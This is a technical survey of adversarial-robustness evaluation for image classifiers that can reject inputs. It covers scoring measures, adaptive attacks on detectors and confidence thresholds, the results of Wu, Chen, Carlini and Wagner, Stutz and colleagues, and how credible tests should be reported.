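AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

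For an accuracy of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.77, the AUGRC is 0.168, meaning that accepted errors make up 16.8% of the images when averaged over all levels of coverage. At the same accuracy, random confidence would give 23.5% and a perfect ranking 11.0%. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.30 would correctly score much worse, at 28.7%, despite a slightly better AUROC of 0.80. In practice, switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scoring methods on five of six datasets.

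Such an average is useful for comparing methods, but a deployed system uses one threshold, and an attacker who knows it only has to get past that one.

### Robust error with detection

The measures so far score one attacked version of each image. A real attacker can try many versions and needs only one to succeed. Robust error with detection, which Florian Tramèr introduced, allows for this. Write f(x) for the model's output, which is either a class or "reject". An image x with the correct label y counts as an error if

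f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is neither y nor "reject" for some x′ within ε of x

Rejecting the clean image is an error, but rejecting a perturbed version is not. Robust accuracy with detection is 100% minus this error.

In the example, the robust error with detection is at least 37.5%. It is probably higher, partly because some images will be wrong or rejected even before the attack. Also, the 95 rejected errors came from one perturbation per image, and another perturbation might produce a more confident error. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) searched for such perturbations on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. A confidence threshold raised the network's robust accuracy with detection from 47.6% to 50.0%, with 13% of clean images rejected.

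The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Pang and colleagues' trained rejector, rectified confidence, had higher accuracy on accepted inputs than a plain threshold (58.21% versus 57.30%). In Chen and colleagues' tests, which also used a smaller network and stronger attacks, it had lower robust accuracy with detection (48.8% versus 50.0%).

### What a rejection costs

Robust error with detection does not count rejecting a perturbed image as an error, however small the perturbation. Chen and colleagues object that a model can score well while rejecting images it could easily have classified. Their example is CCAT, Stutz and colleagues' training method, which lowers a network's confidence on perturbed images. On MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of the clean digits and reached 75.50% robust accuracy with detection. But for 99.30% of the digits, it rejected at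 least one version perturbed by no more than 0.02, about 5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

Such rejections can cause problems. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. An attacker could also trigger rejections to make the system unusable.

Chen and colleagues therefore assign each rejection a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the size r of the perturbation. Rejecting a clean image costs 1, the same as an accepted error, and the cost never rises as the perturbation grows. They use two forms:

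step loss: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

ramp loss: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t

With a budget of 8/255, rejecting a perturbation of size 2/255 has a ramp loss of 0.75 for t = 1 and 0.32 for t = 4. The step loss is 1 if the perturbation is within the fraction α₀ of the budget and 0 otherwise.

The total robust loss is the average, over test images, of the worst result that the attacker can achieve:

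E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(x + δ) ]

Here the loss is 1 for an accepted error, ℓ(‖δ‖) for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. For a model without a reject option, this is the ordinary robust error.

The result depends on the chosen form of ℓ, which may differ between applications. Chen and colleagues therefore also recommend reporting a robustness curve. For each α between 0 and 1, the curve gives the share of images that meet two conditions:

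- The model classifies every perturbation of size up to αε correctly, without rejecting any.
- The model either rejects or correctly classifies every perturbation of size up to ε.

At α = 0, the only rejections that count as errors are those of clean images, so the curve starts at robust accuracy with detection. At α = 1, every rejection counts as an error, so the curve ends at ordinary robust accuracy, and a reject option can only lower the score there. The curve is flat for a classifier without a reject option.

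If a model classifies an image correctly under perturbations up to 3/255 and rejects it under all larger ones up to 8/255, the image counts as a success for α up to 3/8 and as a failure for larger α. With the ramp loss and t = 1, the attacker's best perturbation is just above 3/255, which gives a loss of 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. This equals the length of the range of α over which the image counts as a failure. In general, the total robust loss for this ramp is the area above the curve, and for a step loss it is the gap between the curve and 100% at α₀.

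CCAT's curve on MNIST drops from 75.5% at α = 0 to 0.6% at α = 0.05. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with a confidence threshold, the curve initially falls only from 50.0% at α = 0 to 49.9% at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, the perturbation limit is a tenth of 8/255, or 0.8/255, which is less than the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. If the attacker must supply an ordinary image file, a step loss with α₀ = 0.1 therefore penalises only the rejection of clean images.

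The assumption that rejecting large perturbations does little harm may not hold either. An attacker who wants to stop the system can use the whole perturbation budget, and the ramp loss for rejecting an input perturbed that much is zero. Where any rejection does serious harm, the relevant score is the one at α = 1.

### Attacking the classifier and the rejector together

Ordinary PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, which means lowering the probability of the correct class. An attacker facing a confidence threshold needs a wrong class with high probability, and with more than two classes the two aims can conflict. Suppose that the first class is correct, the threshold is 0.6, and the attacker has two perturbations to choose from:

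| Perturbation | Class probabilities | Cross-entropy loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.46, 0.44 | 2.30 | Rejected |
| B | 0.25, 0.70, 0.05 | 1.39 | Accepted error |

PGD prefers A because its loss is higher, but only B gets past the rejector. Stutz and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of the most likely wrong class:

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} max_{k ≠ y} p_k(x + δ)

This objective works for every threshold above 0.5. If the highest probability an attack can reach for a wrong class is below the threshold, the classifier rejects every input it would misclassify.

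The attacker's objective depends on how the classifier rejects inputs. If a separate network produces an acceptance score, the attacker raises both that score and the probability of a wrong class. If the rejector has no usable gradient, the attacker can approximate one, as Athalye and colleagues did. To measure the rest of the robustness curve, a tester needs a second attack that tries to make the classifier reject slightly perturbed inputs. If the classifier rejects inputs below a confidence threshold, this attack minimises the highest class probability.

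An attack with the right objective can still miss many errors if it searches poorly. Stutz and colleagues' own attack on CCAT already maximised confidence. Chen and colleagues targeted each wrong class separately and tried three step sizes, which lowered CCAT's robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 from 43.7% to 27.7%. At twice the perturbation budget used in training, this accuracy fell from 38.2% to 8.8%. Chen and colleagues' attack used only 200 iterations and 5 random starts per setting, compared with 1,000 and 10 for the older attack.

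### Ten broken detectors

Researchers learned to attack the rejector after a series of failures. By 2017, many had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows its design but not its parameters, and one who knows everything about it.

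Six of the ten detectors did much worse against a strong attack than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. An attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Some of the detectors used a second network to tell natural images from attacked ones. To get past such a detector, Carlini and Wagner merged both networks into a single classifier with one extra class for "attack". If z_j are the classifier's scores and d is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags an image, the extra class has the score

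(d + 1) · max_j z_j

If the highest ordinary score is 8, a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a score of 12, so the classifier rejects the image. A detector score of −0.5 gives the extra class 4, so the image passes. An ordinary attack on the merged classifier therefore has to fool both networks. On MNIST, a detector of this kind caught 98% of the attacks designed without regard to it and none of those designed to evade it. The attacks designed to evade it needed perturbations only about 10% larger than attacks on the undefended network.

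Other detectors relied on incidental features of a dataset. One looked for unusual patterns in an image's principal components, the directions in which a dataset varies most and least. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of the digit images are nearly always black and attacks had changed them. An attacker can evade it by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the method found no difference between clean and adversarial images.

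The most effective detector switched off neurons at random and checked whether the output varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The attack's loss function varied too widely for gradient descent to work well, so they replaced it with an average over several copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, so a tester who had stopped after the first would have greatly overstated the strength of the defence. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still could not see them.

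These results show that detecting attacks that were not designed to evade the detector proves little. They leave open how much a rejector adds to a PGD-trained model at 8/255, because the detectors protected ordinary networks and the attacks looked for the smallest successful perturbation without a fixed budget.

### The AutoAttack trap

AutoAttack can give badly misleading results for models with a reject option. Pang and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 network with rectified confidence, using a rejection threshold that kept 95% of the correct predictions. Accuracy was 48.62% without rejection and 84.32% on accepted images. Out of 1,000 images, the rejector would have caught about 428 of the 514 errors. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 25.20% without rejection to 70.99% on accepted images.

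Pang and colleagues explain that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an error. The 486 correct predictions were therefore made on clean images, for which confidence is usually high. For the other 514, AutoAttack only had to produce a wrong label, not a confident one. The rejector had to separate clean images from attacked images with low-confidence labels, which is much easier than separating correct predictions from wrong ones when every image has been perturbed.

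Other attacks give far lower accepted accuracy. The same kind of model scored 56.18% under an attack that tried each wrong class in turn, even though it did not target the rejector. Adaptive attacks lower accepted accuracy further. For a PGD-trained network with a plain confidence threshold, it was 56.73% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, 54.91% when the attack aimed for high confidence, and 52.19% when it did so for every wrong class. Rectified confidence did somewhat better than the plain threshold in these tests, but was still far below 84%.

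Robust error with detection avoids one of the two problems, because an image that AutoAttack returns unchanged cannot raise the score of the others. The other problem remains because AutoAttack does not aim for high-confidence errors. Chen and colleagues compared it with attacks that do, using a rejector that rejects images near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with detection was 60.7% under AutoAttack and 57.4% under the strongest of the other attacks. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the corresponding figures for a TRADES-trained version were 71.1% and 62.9%.

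### What a credible test reports

Carlini and Wagner ended their study with advice for designers of detectors, most of which the papers they examined had not followed. Together with the later work on scoring, it suggests that a test of a reject option should report at least the following:

- how the designers set the threshold, using clean images only, and what share of correct and incorrect clean predictions it rejects
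- clean and robust accuracy for the same classifier without the reject option
- robust accuracy with detection, and the robustness curve or at least its two ends
- the objective of an attack on the classifier and rejector together, with the step sizes, iterations and random starts used
- the worst result for each image across all attacks, including attacks that target every wrong class
- results on a harder dataset than MNIST, with code that lets others try to break the defence

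## Does an adversarially trained model's confidence show which predictions are wrong?

The simplest way to add a reject option to a PGD-trained model is to reject predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold, which needs no additional network or training. An attacker can get past the threshold only by making the model confidently wrong. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, argued that adversarial training makes this difficult, because confident errors have a very high loss, which PGD training is designed to reduce. In their experiments on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a threshold caught most errors at small perturbation budgets but few at the budget used in training.

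### A bound on confident errors

Wu and colleagues started from a common assumption about natural images, that those of different classes lie in separate regions of the space of all possible images. A good model would be confident only in or near these regions, so its confident predictions of different classes would lie well apart. They made this precise with a separation property. For a confidence threshold t, a distance δ and a share q, a model has the property if

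Pr_(x,y) [ p_k(x′) ≥ t for some class k ≠ y and some x′ within δ of x ] ≤ q

For example, with t = 0.9, q = 0.1 and δ = 8/255, the property allows at most one image in ten to have a perturbed version within the budget for which the model gives a wrong class a probability of 0.9 or more. It does not limit errors made with lower confidence.

A model with a low adversarial loss has this property, and the proof is short. Let r be the average worst-case cross-entropy loss, which PGD training tries to minimise. Suppose a wrong class reaches a probability of at least t somewhere near an image. The probabilities add up to 1, so the correct class has at most 1 − t there, and the loss is at least −ln(1 − t). The worst-case loss for this image is at least as high. If a share s of all images are like this, they alone contribute s · (−ln(1 − t)) to the average, and the other images cannot contribute less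 than zero. Therefore

s ≤ r / (−ln(1 − t))

The table gives this upper limit for two values of r.

| Threshold t | −ln(1 − t) | Limit for r = 0.5 | Limit for r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 72% | 173% |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 22% | 52% |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 11% | 26% |

The limit is 100% or more, and therefore uninformative, at every threshold up to 1 − e^(−r), which is 0.39 for r = 0.5 and 0.70 for r = 1.2.

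The bound is weak for low-confidence errors because they add little to the loss. When a model chooses a wrong class, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. A model with r = 0.5 could therefore have errors near up to 72% of images. Wu and colleagues showed that no tighter limit is possible without further assumptions. If the worst perturbation produced an even split between the correct class and a wrong one for 72% of images, and the loss were zero on the rest, r would be about 0.5. Training that succeeds only moderately may therefore leave many low-confidence errors, which a threshold could catch, but far fewer confident ones.

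The bound on confident errors only helps if the correct predictions are confident, which it does not guarantee. A model that gives ten classes equal probability on every input makes no confident errors, but a threshold would reject everything. With the squared loss (1 − p_y)² in place of cross-entropy, the bound becomes r/t², which never falls below r however high the threshold t is. In both cases, r is the exact worst-case loss on new images. PGD underestimates this loss, so using its estimate makes the bound too low.

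### Tests on a PGD-trained network

Wu and colleagues tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each of 300 random test images, they used a modified version of an attack by Carlini and Wagner to search for a perturbation within that budget that made the network assign a probability of at least 0.9 to a wrong class. They found one for 26 images (8.7%), compared with 277 (92.3%) for an ordinarily trained version of the network.

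From these counts, they calculated with 90% probability that confident errors exist near at most 18.7% of images for the PGD-trained network, and near at least 82.3% for the ordinary one. The second figure is sound because every successful attack proves that an error exists. But the 18.7% limit is unsound because it allows only for an unlucky sample of images, not for errors that the search missed. In their next experiment, a stronger attack with the same budget found equally confident errors for 29.7% of the images that the PGD-trained network normally classifies correctly. That is about 26% of all test images, even if no misclassified image has a confident error nearby.

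Wu and colleagues tested rejection directly on 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly. They attacked each image with 100 steps of PGD from 10 random starts. The attack targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the error with the highest confidence, in order to get past a threshold. The table gives the share of images for which the attack produced an error that the model accepted.

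| Perturbation budget | No rejection | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Correct clean inputs kept | 100% | 87–90% | 83–86% | 73–77% |

At a budget of 0.010, a threshold of 0.95 reduces the errors from 11% to 1.1% and keeps 82.5% of the correct clean inputs. At 0.030, the same threshold reduces them only from 34.7% to 26.8% and keeps 86.0%. It catches nine out of ten errors at the smaller budget but fewer than one in four at the larger one. (The share of clean inputs kept should not depend on the attacker's budget, so the small differences probably come from using different samples of images.)

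Rejection barely reduces the attack's success against the ordinary network. Wu and colleagues tested this network only at 0.010, where the attack succeeded on 99.3% of the images. Rejecting predictions with confidence below 0.99 lowered this to 98.9%. The ordinary network is also more confident on clean images than the adversarially trained one, and 92.6% of them passed that threshold.

The result at 0.010 looks much worse under robust error with detection, which also counts the rejection of a clean image as an error. Without a reject option, this error is 11% for the 1,000 images. A threshold of 0.95 raises it to at least 17.5%, because the model rejects 17.5% of the clean versions. The other two thresholds also raise the error. A lower threshold might help, but Wu and colleagues tested none below 0.90.

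At 0.030, the table does not show whether a threshold of 0.95 helps. The robust error is 34.7% without rejection, and the robust error with detection is between 26.8% and 40.8%, depending on how many of the images with accepted errors are also rejected when clean. The true figure is probably in the lower part of this range, because images that start with low confidence should be easier to attack. Chen and colleagues later found a gain of only 2.4 points for a PGD-trained network with a confidence threshold.

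### Why the threshold fails near the training budget

Wu and colleagues suggested two reasons why confidence "loses control" at distances near 0.030. One is that gradient descent cannot search such a large region well, so training may make the confidence reliable only close to each image. The other is that the training objective is too strict, because changing every pixel value by 0.03 can amount to adding nearly random noise, and a model perhaps should not have to be correct for every such image. They proposed training the model to be correct only within a smaller distance, such as 0.01, and to have low confidence beyond it.

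There is no strong evidence that the search is weak. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts and reached similar losses each time, and years of better attacks on the released network found only three points more errors than 20-step PGD. Croce and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best attack on this network was only 0.03 points ahead of the second-best, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third. Short PGD searches therefore find nearly all the known errors. The difference between Wu and colleagues' two attacks shows that confident errors can be harder to find, but the more successful one was PGD, the method used in training.

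The argument about random noise is weaker. An image with random changes of 8 steps per colour value is still easy to recognise, and random changes do little harm to a PGD-trained network. The PGD-trained network of Sournac and colleagues correctly classified 76.1% of images with common corruptions such as noise, fog and changes in contrast, compared with 51.6% under AutoAttack. Many of these corruptions alter pixel values by far more than 0.03, so carefully chosen changes are the problem.

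The training objective is too strict for some images, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that even human accuracy would level off near 90%. But this could explain errors on only about a tenth of the images, and the attack on Mądry and colleagues' network caused errors on more than a third. Later models reach about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget, so training can satisfy the objective much more fully than it did for this network.

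A simpler explanation is that the worst-case loss on test images was still high. The rejection table gives a minimum for it. At 0.030, the attack reached a confidence of at least 0.99 for 16.0% of the images, and each of these has a loss of at least 4.61. Another 10.8% have errors with a confidence between 0.95 and 0.99 and a loss of at least 3.00. The next 2.9% have a loss of at least 2.30, and the remaining 5.0% of at least 0.69. Together these give an average of

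0.160 × 4.61 + 0.108 × 3.00 + 0.029 × 2.30 + 0.050 × 0.69 ≈ 1.16

With r = 1.16, the bound allows half of the images to have a nearby point that the model misclassifies with a confidence of 0.9 or more. The 29.7% that Wu and colleagues found is within this limit, so the failure at 0.030 does not contradict their theory. At 0.010, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.12. The loss may well have been lower on the training images than on the test images, since adversarially trained networks are prone to robust overfitting.

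The table also shows accepted errors rising steadily as the budget grows, with no sudden failure at 0.030. With a threshold of 0.95, they rise from 1.1% to 2.9%, 9% and 26.8%. This is expected if confidence changes gradually with the input. An attacker with a small budget can only just cross the decision boundary, where confidence is low, while one with a larger budget can reach a region where the model is confident of the wrong class. In an ordinary network, confidence can change so quickly that even a budget of 0.010 is enough to reach such a region. This fits another finding of Croce and colleagues, that adversarial training makes a network's outputs vary more smoothly than ordinary training does.

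### Moving an input to its most confident neighbour

A rejected input gets no label at all. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried to recover the correct label by looking for a more confident prediction nearby. If an attack has pushed an image just across a decision boundary, a confident and correct prediction may still be close. They replace the input x with its most confident neighbour within a distance ξ,

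z* = argmax_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ξ} max_k p_k(z)

and return the model's prediction for z*. Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat gives "dog" a probability of 0.50 and "cat" 0.45. If the search can raise "cat" to 0.97 but "dog" only to 0.85, the system returns "cat".

The search runs a PGD attack for each class, changing the input to make that class as probable as possible, and then chooses the result with the highest probability. Wu and colleagues also described versions that penalise distance from the input or look for the nearest point above a set confidence, but they tested only the plain version.

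An attacker moves the image by up to η, and the search then moves it by up to ξ, so the search is reliable only if the model makes no confident errors within η + ξ of the original image. If the model makes none out to 0.030, and η and ξ are equal, the defence can handle attacks of up to 0.015, about half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The model must also confidently assign the correct class to some image within ξ of each attacked image. Wu and colleagues proved that the system works under these two conditions, but did not prove that a PGD-trained network meets them.

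The experiment used radii of 0.010 and 0.015 and 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. For each image, a 1,000-step PGD attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 9,000 attacked images.

| | η = ξ = 0.010 | η = ξ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before the search | 352 | 469 |
| Wrong labels that the search corrected | 94 | 114 |
| Correct labels that the search made wrong | 27 | 20 |
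| Wrong labels after the search | 285 | 375 |

The search corrected about a quarter of the errors and introduced a few new ones, so the error rate fell from 3.9% to 3.2% at 0.010 and from 5.2% to 4.2% at 0.015. Wu and colleagues gave more emphasis to the finding that the correct label was among the search's two most confident results for 99.4% of the attacked images at 0.010 and 98.9% at 0.015. But a classifier has to return one label, and the network already labelled 96.1% and 94.8% of these images correctly without the search.

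These error rates also understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one of the nine attacks on an image to succeed. In the rejection experiment, where each image counted once, the corresponding rates without a defence were 11% and 14%. Wu and colleagues did not report a per-image rate for the search or the search's effect on clean images.

A more serious limitation is that the attacks were designed for the original network, and the search was then applied to the results. An attacker who knows about the search would look for an image whose most confident neighbour has the wrong label. The search might even help the attacker by moving the image further from the original than the attack budget allows. If the attack and search radii are both 0.015, the final point can be 0.030 away, and at that distance 29.7% of images have errors with a confidence of at least 0.9. The attack would succeed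 wherever such an error is more confident than any correct prediction within the search radius.

The method also requires much more computation than an ordinary prediction, which takes a single pass through the network. Ten searches of 500 steps require 5,000 gradient computations per image. Classifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 60% as many gradient computations as training the network for 200 epochs with seven-step PGD. Wu and colleagues suggested reducing the computation by replacing the ten searches with one that makes the output probabilities as concentrated as possible, but they did not report results for this version.

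Later defences that adjust the input before classifying it have performed poorly. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) proposed a layer that changes the input to raise confidence in the label the model already predicts. Unlike Wu and colleagues' search, this does not normally change the label, so it cannot correct an error and can only make errors harder for an attacker to find. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested the layer with an attack that uses only the predicted labels, not the confidence. Robust accuracy was 66.6% with or without the layer, whereas the 2021 paper had reported 79.2% with it. Images made by attacking the network without the layer lowered accuracy to 63.7%, again with or without the layer.

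The re-test covered that layer and eight other defences, all of which optimise something for each input at test time. None was significantly better than an ordinary robust network, four made the underlying network less robust, and predictions took 2 to 518 times as long. The re-test did not include Wu and colleagues' search, so the results do not refute it, but they make its small gains doubtful until someone attacks the whole system.

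### Underconfident models that still make confident errors

Later studies measured confidence across many adversarially trained models. Most of them examined calibration, which describes how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure sorts n predictions into groups b by confidence and averages the gaps:

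ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in a group, and ECE is the expected calibration error. A model that is right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 66% is underconfident, and its calibration error is at least 21 percentage points.

Adversarially trained models tend to be underconfident on clean images. Among the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench that defend against l-infinity attacks, Croce and colleagues found an average calibration error of 21%, compared with 3.71% for an ordinary network. One model's error reached 70%. Most models trained with l2 budgets were underconfident too, although one had an error of 1.41%, lower than the ordinary network's.

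Temperature rescaling is a simple correction that divides all scores by a constant T before the softmax. A value below 1 raises the confidence. With T = 0.5, the probabilities 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 become about 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05. Croce and colleagues found that rescaling greatly reduced the calibration error of robust models but still left it above that of the ordinary network. Rescaling doesn't change any predicted label and largely preserves the order of the inputs by confidence, so it affects which threshold a designer should choose more than how well a threshold can separate correct predictions from errors.

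How much adversarial training affects calibration varies between studies. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports a calibration error of 3.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images after l-infinity adversarial training, and 2.9% after ordinary training. On corrupted images, the error was lower after adversarial training (10.8%) than after ordinary training (16.6%). *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 adversarially trained models with ordinary counterparts on ImageNet. The adversarially trained models were slightly worse calibrated, but the statistical evidence was weak. Across all 326 models in the study, robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated.

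*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) seems to disagree with RobustBench. It compares 71 robust models with ordinary networks of the same designs and reports calibration errors on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for the robust models and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The 0.67 figure is hard to reconcile with the usual measure of calibration error. Most of the ordinary networks were about 95% accurate and highly confident, so their confidence could exceed their overall accuracy by only about 5 points. The paper's figures therefore should not be compared directly with RobustBench's.

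Grabinski and colleagues' main finding is compatible with the other studies. They use "overconfidence" to mean the average confidence of a model's wrong predictions, which is lower for robust models even on clean images. A model can be underconfident on average and still make some errors with high confidence, and only those errors help an attacker who must exceed a confidence threshold.

A confidence threshold works well only if correct predictions tend to rank above wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means a random ranking. These are their results for two pairs of CIFAR-10 networks.

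| Network | Training | Clean images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 18 layers | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WRN-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WRN-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

On clean images, adversarial training makes confidence slightly worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Under PGD, the ordinary networks are usually more confident when they are wrong than when they are right, while the adversarially trained networks' confidence gives an almost perfect ranking. Grabinski and colleagues caution that this advantage may be specific to attacks like those used in training. Under Square Attack, robust and ordinary networks ranked their predictions about equally well, averaged over all the models in their study. Sournac and colleagues found under AutoAttack that higher robust accuracy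 does not reliably bring a better ranking either.

Values of 0.96 and above also overstate how well confidence identifies errors when the attacker knows about the threshold. Square Attack stopped as soon as the label changed, when confidence is usually still low, and the PGD attack did not search for the most confident wrong class. Wu and colleagues tested an attack that did. At a budget of 0.030, a threshold of 0.95 kept 86% of the correct clean predictions but also accepted 77% of the errors, and a threshold of 0.99 kept 77% and accepted 46%. Connecting the points for their three thresholds with straight lines gives an area under the ROC curve of about 0.64, much closer to a random ranking than to a perfect one.

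## Can training make confidence a better signal for rejection?

PGD training trains a network to predict the correct label with as much confidence as possible at every point within the perturbation budget. The network may well stay confident when it misclassifies an attacked image, which would make confidence of little use for rejecting the error. Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, so that a confidence threshold can catch attacked images. Evidential adversarial training, from July 2026, takes almost the opposite approach and aims to prevent an attack from changing the network's output at all.

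### A label that fades with distance

CCAT changes two parts of the usual training loop, the attack and the label. For each batch of images, the program does the following:

1. Leave half of the images unperturbed, with their ordinary labels.
2. For each image in the other half, use PGD to find the perturbation within the budget that gives some wrong class the highest probability, max_{k≠y} p_k(x + δ).
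3. Compute a weight from the size of that perturbation: λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.
4. Replace the label with a target distribution over the K classes. Every class gets (1 − λ)/K, and the correct class gets an additional λ.
5. Update the model to lower the cross-entropy loss on both halves.

The exponent ρ controls how quickly the label fades. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10, which makes the change very steep. With ten classes, the targets are:

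| Size of perturbation | λ | Target for the correct class | Target for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A tenth of the budget | 0.349 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Half the budget | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The whole budget | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At a tenth of the budget, for example, λ is 0.9^10 = 0.349, and the correct class gets a probability of 0.349 + 0.651/10 = 0.41. From about half the budget onwards, the network should give every class about the same probability. The clean half of the batch trains it to predict labels rather than do this for every input.

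The method resembles label smoothing, except that the amount of smoothing depends on the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues hoped that the low confidence would carry over to attacks not used in training. Low confidence is reasonable for almost any input, whereas a network cannot sensibly remain confident in the label "cat" arbitrarily far from a photograph of a cat.

### Two points within reach of each other

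Stutz and colleagues also argued that fading the label protects clean accuracy, and proved it for a very small problem. The only inputs are two numbers, 0 and ε. The input 0 always belongs to class A and occurs 70% of the time, and ε always belongs to class B and occurs the other 30%. A classifier can easily label both correctly, but an attacker with a budget of ε can change either input into the other.

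Adversarial training therefore gives the model examples of both classes at both points. At ε, the clean B inputs have a weight of 0.3 and the attacked A inputs, still labelled A, have a weight of 0.7, so the optimal prediction gives A a probability of 0.7. The same holds at 0, so the model predicts A everywhere and gets 30% of clean inputs wrong. In general, the error equals the probability of the rarer input, and adding clean examples to each batch doesn't change this.

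CCAT trains the model to give each class a probability of one half on an input that has moved by the full budget. At ε, class B now gets 0.3 from the clean inputs and half of 0.7 from the attacked ones, for a total of 0.65. At 0, class A gets 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The model therefore classifies both clean inputs correctly. This requires λ at distance ε to be less than the rarer input's probability divided by the more common input's, which here is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. CCAT meets this condition because its λ is zero at that distance.

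The proof covers only clean accuracy, although Stutz and colleagues describe the result as reconciling robustness with accuracy. If an attacker moves an A input to ε, it becomes identical to a clean B input, so no rejector can accept one and reject the other. If the model accepts both points, every input has an accepted, misclassified version, and the robust error with detection is 100%. Always answering A would reduce the error to 30%. The situation is also unusual for photographs, since Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes lie more than twice the usual budget apart.

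### The original results

Stutz and colleagues trained a small 20-layer network on l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.03 and tested it against several other kinds of attack. Some limited the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all changes, or the l0 norm, which counts how many values change. Another could repaint a border three pixels wide. The threshold kept 99% of correct clean predictions. The table gives the error rate among images with at least one accepted version within the attack's limits. An image counts as an error if any accepted version has the wrong label.

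| Attack | SVHN, PGD training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, PGD training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.03 (as in training) | 48.3% | 39.1% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| l-infinity, 0.06 | 87.1% | 53.1% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| l2, 2 | 99.5% | 29.0% | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| l1, 24 | 99.8% | 31.7% | 98.0% | 58.8% |
| l0, 10 | 89.4% | 3.5% | 72.3% | 23.0% |
| Repainted border | 26.0% | 3.7% | 79.6% | 66.1% |

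CCAT did far better than PGD training against most of the unfamiliar attacks. It also rejected every image in a test that started from random noise and searched nearby for images classified with high confidence, while the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network accepted 72.5% of these images. Against the attack used in training, CCAT did better on SVHN but worse on CIFAR-10, where it was even further behind Mądry and colleagues' larger network, which had an error of 45.1%.

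CCAT lowered clean accuracy much less than adversarial training usually does. Before any rejection, its clean error on CIFAR-10 was 10.1%, compared with 19.4% after PGD training and 8.3% after ordinary training of the same network.

Almost all of CCAT's robustness comes from the rejector. When Stutz and colleagues removed the threshold, the robust error on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, compared with 61.3% for a network trained with PGD on batches that were also half clean. The CCAT network still mislabels nearly all attacked images, but with low confidence. Its robustness therefore depends on whether an attacker can make it mislabel images with high confidence.

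### Signs of an incomplete search

Stutz and colleagues took the evaluation seriously. They ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the most confident error found for each image. But the details suggest that these attacks missed many errors. On SVHN, the error rate of CCAT depended heavily on how the PGD attack searched:

| Attack on SVHN | PGD training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps from the clean image | 46.2% | 5.0% |
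| 1,000 steps from the clean image | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| 2,000 steps from the clean image | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| 2,000 steps from a random start | 51.8% | 5.2% |
| All attacks and restarts together | 56.0% | 39.1% |

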